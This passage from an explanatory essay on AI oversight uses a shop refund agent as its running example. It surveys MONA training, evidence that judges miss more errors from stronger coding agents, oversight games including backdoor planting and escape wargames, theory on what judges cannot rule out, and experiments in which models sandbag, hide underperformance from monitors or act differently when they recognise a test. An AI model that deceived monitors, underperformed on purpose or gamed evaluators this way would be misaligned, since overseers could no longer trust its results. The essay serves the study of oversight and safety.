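An agent trained with MONA learns only plans that make sense to its overseer, so it would probably learn neither harmful surprises nor useful ones like Move 37. In the shop, the agent might never learn to offer a new lid for a leaking bottle if the judge sees no reason for it to open the parts catalogue.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent always picks the best action by the expert's own estimate, which the expert may not do. Lindner gives the everyday example that he often recognises an excellent research proposal he would not have thought of himself.

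Nobody knows how far an agent trained on approval can surpass its evaluator. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea but had no such result to report. Comparing the trained program with an ordinary Go program would show how much MONA reduces performance.

Byrnes, whose 2023 essay describes essentially the same method, agrees that it removes the incentive it targets. But he expects it to severely limit what advanced systems can do. The agent is rewarded only for the judge's opinion of its next step, not for the project's success, so the judge must pick the one useful proposal out of perhaps a million that look similar. This is especially hard with experiments and enquiries, because their value often becomes clear only once the answer arrives.

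Shah's comments on the post partly answer Byrnes's objection. He was responding to the worry that an agent would learn to please its judge and get nothing done. If an agent is supposed to book a table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. This works because the overseer understands the task and soon notices the mistake. Byrnes's objection is strongest when the overseer does neither, as in his earlier example of designing an aeroplane.

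Byrnes also allows that MONA may not reduce the performance of weaker systems, and may even improve it. The programming experiment fits that view, since the MONA agent wrote better code. However, the designers built the task so that ordinary training would go wrong. The experiment doesn't show how MONA would affect performance on a task with a sound evaluator, where it is less useful.

For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring rather than use MONA. They suggested considering MONA early only where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss them. Shah wrote at the time that there was little serious reward hacking. That is harder to claim now that METR's estimate for a leading model can change so much depending on how cheating is treated. But MONA would help only with cheating that takes several steps to set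 up, and METR's figures don't show how much of the cheating was of that kind.

### Training practice in 2026

No developer appears to have announced that it trains a leading model with MONA. Part of the reason may be that agents trained with MONA almost always earn less of the reward that developers measure, even when their real work is better. To use it, a team would have to distrust its own evaluator enough to accept a lower score.

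Developers can more easily control what the evaluator sees during training. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its graders do not see the model's reasoning during training. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. People who later read it for signs of cheating would then have much weaker evidence. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that if any monitor's verdict feeds into ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour.

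A reward for the final answer can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both, so hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't make it a faithful record. Hiding it also gives up the kind of feedback that helped Uesato and colleagues reduce faulty reasoning. This matters less for an agent that acts in the world, since an evaluator can still score its tool calls, their results and its messages to the customer.

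The shop could follow the same rule by basing rewards on the database and the agent's actions, and using the reasoning only to find runs that a person should read. When that person finds cheating, the shop should repair the check that let it through. If the shop keeps retraining the agent and selects the version whose reasoning is flagged least often, it has made the reasoning part of the reward.

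## How evaluators hold up as agents become more capable

A judge can become less reliable as the agent it judges becomes more capable, even if the judge stays the same. A weak agent makes mistakes that most judges would notice, such as submitting a patch that does nothing. As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may look more like good work.

### Three fixed judges and 35 coding agents

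Li's study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified measured how well evaluators hold up as agents become more capable. The 35 agents ran on versions of the same simple software and differed mainly in their language model. Three judges assessed the agents' patches for the same 250 problems under unchanged instructions, and the study compared their judgments with the results of the benchmark's tests.

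| Judge | Lowest false acceptance rate for any agent | Median | Highest | Rank correlation with the agent's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% | 0.87 |

The rank correlation between agents' success rates and false acceptance averaged 0.82 across the three judges. A correlation of 1 means that both measures put the agents in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

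Strong agents fail mainly on hard problems, where the judges accepted more wrong patches regardless of which agent wrote them. To account for this, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same problem, and the correlations use this comparison instead of the raw rates in the other columns. On this measure, the judges' false acceptance rates were still 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

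The judges accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' correct patches, but their acceptance of incorrect patches rose more. The Youden index, which is the acceptance rate for correct patches minus the rate for incorrect ones, therefore fell as agents became more capable, with an average rank correlation of −0.75.

Li later repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different system for running coding agents, on the same 250 problems. The average correlation was 0.94 for false acceptance and −0.94 for the Youden index. Leaving out any one configuration made little difference. False acceptance also tended to rise with the success rate of web agents for all 15 evaluators in AgentRewardBench, although four agents are too few to rule out chance.

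The evidence comes from one author. The agents are public configurations that differ in many ways besides ability, so the study can't show that ability itself causes the errors. The test labels are imperfect, and if the tests wrongly reject more patches from strong agents, the judges may have been right to accept those patches. Li checked for this using the GPT-5.5 adjudicator described earlier, which disputed failed test results about equally often for strong and weak agents. No human reviewer has yet confirmed the adjudicator's verdicts.

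GPT-6 Sol belongs to a later generation than the GPT-5 models behind some of the agents in the study, yet its false acceptance rate also rose with the agents' ability. The problem can therefore appear even when the judge is probably more capable than the agent, at least if the judge can't run the code.

### When more bad work gets through

A higher false acceptance rate doesn't always mean that more bad work gets through, because a better agent also fails less often. Suppose the shop's evaluator still accepts 90% of successful runs, but its false acceptance rate doubles when the agent improves:

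| | Old agent | Better agent, same tasks | Better agent, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad runs passed per 100 runs | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of passed runs that are bad | 16% | 6% | 27% |

If the tasks stay the same, the shop can trust a pass more than before, even though the evaluator has become worse at catching failures. But companies tend to give better agents harder work. Once that brings the success rate back down to 60%, more than a quarter of the runs the evaluator passes are bad.

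### Games between an overseer and a stronger model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a model deliberately tries to defeat a weaker overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

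With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins about 9% of games.

Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They concede that such votes may partly reflect what people like. They then estimated how each game rating changes with general ability. The four games were:

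- Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them;
- Debate, in which a judge hears two models argue opposite answers and decides which is right;
- Backdoor Code, in which a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has planted in a program;
- Wargames, in which a monitor tries to contain a fictional AI system, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

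The side that gained more from general ability differed between games. In Mafia, the villagers gained more than the hidden enemy. In Debate, the judges improved on most question sets, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. In Backdoor Code, the models planting faults gained more than the reviewers, but only because more of their faults worked. Stronger models were no better at getting a working fault past the reviewer.

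That seems to conflict with Li's finding that judges miss more of the stronger agents' errors. One possible explanation is that whoever plants a fault knows about it, whereas a coding agent's failed patch usually contains a mistake the agent missed. A judge built on a similar model may miss it too.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates were lower for stronger targets.

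Debate's figure is much higher than those for the other games, but the figures have different baselines. A judge guessing at random between two answers would be right about half the time, while one guessing which of six players is the enemy would be right much less often.

The numbers aren't estimates of how often an ordinary evaluator would catch a fault, because the opponents in these games had instructions to win, while the refund agent that returns the glass bottle has only made a mistake. The games are also much simpler than the situations they represent. Engels and colleagues note that a person would often spot the planted faults easily, and that a model that role-plays an escape might not manage a real one.

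The comparison between games is more useful to a designer. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than it helps the opponent. Judging whether a conversation sounds competent probably doesn't meet the first condition, but comparing the shop's database before and after a refund probably does, because an agent that has returned the wrong item can't easily make the database show the right one.

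### What a judge cannot rule out

The games estimate how often oversight fails. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what a judge could establish even if nothing went wrong. For any given judge or agent, the theory sorts all possible inputs into groups, each containing inputs that the judge or agent cannot tell apart. Together these groups form its partition. The theory's one axiom is that a judge's or agent's response depends only on what it perceives of the input, so it must respond the same way to any two inputs in the same group.

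In Mahran's example, a judge of worked solutions in mathematics reads only the final digit. A model that also reads the reasoning can respond exactly like one that reads only the digit, so the judge cannot tell that it reads the reasoning. A model that misreads 8 as 3 can't hide its error, because it has to treat a solution ending in 8 like one ending in 3. The judge sees the difference and will catch the error on one of them.

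In general, a model that makes every distinction the judge makes can pass any test the judge can grade, and it can also imitate a weaker model exactly. A model that can't tell apart two inputs that the judge can will fail once the judge tests both. A pass therefore sets a minimum on what the model can distinguish, but no test result sets a maximum. The shop can show that its agent is able to find the right bottle, but it can't show from behaviour alone that the agent is unable to find a way round the refund limit.

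The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but the agent would still need to know how the judge perceives things to work it out, and would need some reason to use it. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that a response depends only on the current input, which excludes agents that remember earlier steps, and that perception is exact, whereas real models sometimes confuse similar inputs.

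The definition of perception also weakens the reassuring half of the result. Anything a system can copy counts as perceived, so a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word draws every distinction in it, however little it understands. When such a model fails, it fails for lack of skill. Mahran acknowledges this and stresses that drawing a distinction is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task.

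The theory is still a reason to be cautious about claims that an agent cannot do something, but it doesn't imply that agents hide their abilities or that judges get worse as agents improve. It can describe Li's finding, since a wrong patch passes when the judge can't tell it from a correct one, but it doesn't predict that stronger agents will produce more such patches.

### A model of limited evaluation

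Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closer to such a prediction. They adapt a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, which shows that workers shift their effort towards whatever their employer can measure. In the model, good work has many qualities and the evaluator covers only some of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort between the qualities according to these weights:

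covered quality: λ × (evaluator's weight) + (1 − λ) × (designer's weight)

uncovered quality: (1 − λ) × (designer's weight)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the evaluator, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the shop cares equally about correct refunds, which its evaluator checks, and customers' privacy, which it doesn't. Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the designer's weights and the evaluator's weight for refunds all equal 1. If λ is 0.5, refunds have a weight of 1 and privacy has a weight of 0.5, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on refunds and 20% on privacy, although the shop would prefer an even split. If λ is only 0.05, privacy has a weight of 0.95 and the split is about 53% to 47%. Wang and Huang prove that some neglect is inevitable, but it may be too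 small to matter.

This part of the model does not predict worse results from better agents. An agent with four times as much effort to spend would still split it 80 to 20, and both qualities would double. The decline comes from a separate assumption that a fixed evaluator covers less of what matters as the agent becomes more capable. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by arguing that capable agents produce more complex work. They use it only to conjecture that beyond some level of ability an agent would put effort into making its work harder to assess, and that greater ability could then leave the designer worse off.

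They report no experiments. Li's data fit the assumption but don't confirm it, because they show judges making more errors about one quality, whether the patch works, rather than the evaluator covering fewer qualities.

In their model, Wang and Huang prove that evaluation coverage falls towards zero as an agent gains tools, provided spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools can interact, an agent with five tools has 15 things to check (5 tools and 10 pairs), and one with twenty tools has 210 (20 tools and 190 pairs). A team that builds three checks for each tool covers all 15 in the first case but only 60 of 210, or 29%, in the second.

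That count assumes that each thing to check requires separate work. The refund check compares the whole database, so it can catch an unwanted change from any combination of tools. Wang and Huang object that one overall score carries very little information about many qualities. This is a serious problem for training and for finding the cause of a fault, but a check can reject a bad run without identifying what went wrong. The argument is stronger for qualities that the database doesn't record, such as privacy in conversation. A team could test it by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluator doesn't check.

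### Agents that recognise a test

Even a judge that makes no mistakes only assesses how the agent behaves during the test. If the agent recognises the test and acts differently, its results may not predict how it will behave with real customers.

Mahran discusses two experiments in which information about monitoring changed the results. In one, Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) told models to do badly on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. When the models did not know about the monitor, it approved 2–6% of the attempts that lowered the score, compared with 16–36% when they did. Most attempts to hide that they were doing badly on purpose still failed, and most models also became worse at lowering their scores when they tried to hide it.

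Tice and colleagues (2025) instructed Mistral Large to do its best on a test, but the model found a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform, and its score dropped. The score recovered when the researchers deleted the phrase in its instructions about its answers being monitored. We can't tell from one model how common this is, but the experiment shows that a few words about monitoring can change a test result.

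In both experiments, the researchers gave the agents the information about monitoring. In an ordinary test, an agent might infer it from artificial details, such as a shop where every customer's problem neatly matches one rule.

Suppose the shop runs 200 test conversations and finds no leak of customer data. If the agent treats tests like real work, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of conversations leak data. But if the agent recognises 160 of the tests and takes special care in those, only the other 40 show how it normally behaves, and the limit rises to about 7%. If it recognises all of them, the shop learns nothing from the tests about how often the agent leaks data in real work.

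The shop doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised. Counting the tests that the agent mentions in its visible reasoning gives a minimum, since it can recognise a test without writing that down. The shop can run the same task with and without the artificial details and compare the results, or check a random sample of real conversations. A leak during a test is still evidence of a fault, though the agent may be less careful than usual if it thinks the customer is imaginary.

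### Evidence from inside the model

An agent that behaves well in a test may always follow the rules, or it may follow them only when it recognises a test. This is the main argument for also examining how the model works internally. If researchers could see what leads the model to follow a rule, they might be able to tell which kind of agent they have without waiting for it to misbehave.

One tool for this is a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, for example to detect a difference between test conversations and real ones. Mahran shows that probes have the same one-sided limit as judges. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but matching readings don't prove the reverse, because the model may distinguish the inputs in a way the probe misses. Only a probe that preserves all the information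 it reads could show that the distinction is absent.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a model may represent the difference between a test and a real customer without acting on it. To find out whether the model acts on it, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Tice and colleagues used a cruder method that doesn't require understanding the model's internals. They added random noise to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it often raised the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose. When models were told to underperform, their scores rose by a statistically significant amount in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill.

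Further training can also reveal hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples often restored the full ability. Neither result contradicts the partition theory, which covers tests of an unchanged model. Both are encouraging, but the researchers had mostly created the concealment themselves, and concealment that arises during ordinary training may be harder to disrupt.

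Evaluators can use fewer resources by comparing the agent's account with a record it can't alter. Mahran proves that if an agent controls one source of evidence and the evaluator checks that all sources are consistent, the agent can misrepresent only what no other source shows. For example, if a refund agent claims to have returned a steel bottle, the evaluator can check the claim against the item number in the shop's own log. The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator doesn't make this comparison or if the agent can influence the log.

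### Stronger judges and different blind spots

A stronger judge helped in Li's study, where GPT-6 Sol accepted the fewest failed patches. But it also rejected more correct patches, 22% compared with 10% and 13% for the other judges, and its false acceptance rate still rose with agent ability. A team would have to keep replacing the judge as its agents improved. When the agent is already the strongest model available, the team can only give the judge more evidence or better tools.

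Another option is to combine judges with different blind spots. Under the partition theory, an added judge helps only if it can tell apart two inputs that no existing judge can. Three language models that read the same patch may not meet that condition, which could explain why a majority vote didn't remove the error that Li's judges shared. A test suite or an engineer who knows the project would probably add more than a fourth model reading the same patch. This argument rests on the theory, though, and neither source tests mixed panels against a much stronger agent.

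### Debate and a cooperative variant

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who may be less capable than either. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. For the wrong-bottle refund, one model would argue that the run succeeded and the other that it failed. The second would only have to point to the item number, which the judge could check without reading the rest of the trajectory.

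*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) tested debate on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. The experiment measured how much more a model gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives an honest argument a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest one 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

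Honesty had a larger advantage under debate than under any other method tested, and that advantage grew with more persuasive debaters. Judges did worse when they could question a single adviser than when they worked alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the trend promising but not a guarantee for models that surpass people. Results from school mathematics also provide little evidence about large gaps in ability.

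They also explain why a judge's accuracy can be misleading. A judge who believed everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet said, without checking any of it, would have been right more than 90% of the time on a sample of these problems, because the model usually chose the correct answer.

That objection applies to the variant proposed in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer instead of defending its own throughout. On expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method starts from questions on which the models disagree and one of them is right, so standard debate did no better than choosing between their answers at random, which would score about 50%.

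Jiang and colleagues show that when the two models usually reach agreement, the result depends mostly on them and only slightly on the judge's ability. This is useful if both models are honest, but if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will normally accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest and acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if they are not.

Debate has therefore been tested across a substantial gap in ability, but the results are discouraging. The judge did about as well as chance on the expert-level questions, and the estimate from the games was 51.7%. The cooperative variant did better with honest models, but those are not the models that most need oversight. All these debates were about questions with known answers, so they don't show how well debate would work on an agent's long trajectory.

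### Smaller steps

A team might hope to bridge a large gap in ability by dividing it into smaller ones, as in the chain of overseers. The model that Engels and colleagues use shows when this would help. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating:

| | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
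| Overseer wins 50% of games at equal ability | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Overseer wins 91% of games at equal ability | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

In the first row, the overseer has a 24% chance of success at each of the two 200-point steps, so its chance of succeeding at both is 0.24², or about 5.8%. Dividing the gap makes the outcome worse because every step is another chance to fail. In the second row, the overseer has a large advantage at equal ability, so each small step is fairly safe. Two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two.

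The calculation also assumes that a model can be trusted once its overseer has won. A monitor that finds a planted fault has stopped one bad program, but it hasn't shown that the model that wrote it will be a reliable overseer. The only support for chains of overseers is therefore a calculation, and it favours them only for some tasks.

The training method MONA makes steps smaller in another sense, by having the overseer judge one action at a time. In its programming experiment, the judge was a copy of the agent's model, so the experiment did not test a large gap in ability between agent and judge.

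### Fresh audits

A paired audit of every new version, as described earlier, doesn't depend on the judge's error rates staying the same. Li's simulations support this approach for successive versions of coding agents.

The method depends on whether somebody can establish the result, not on whether the agent is more capable than its judges. The shop could audit an agent that handles returns far better than its staff do, because the database would still show which bottle each customer returned. If the same agent proposed a new returns policy and predicted its effect on sales over five years, the staff would have no labels until the five years had passed.
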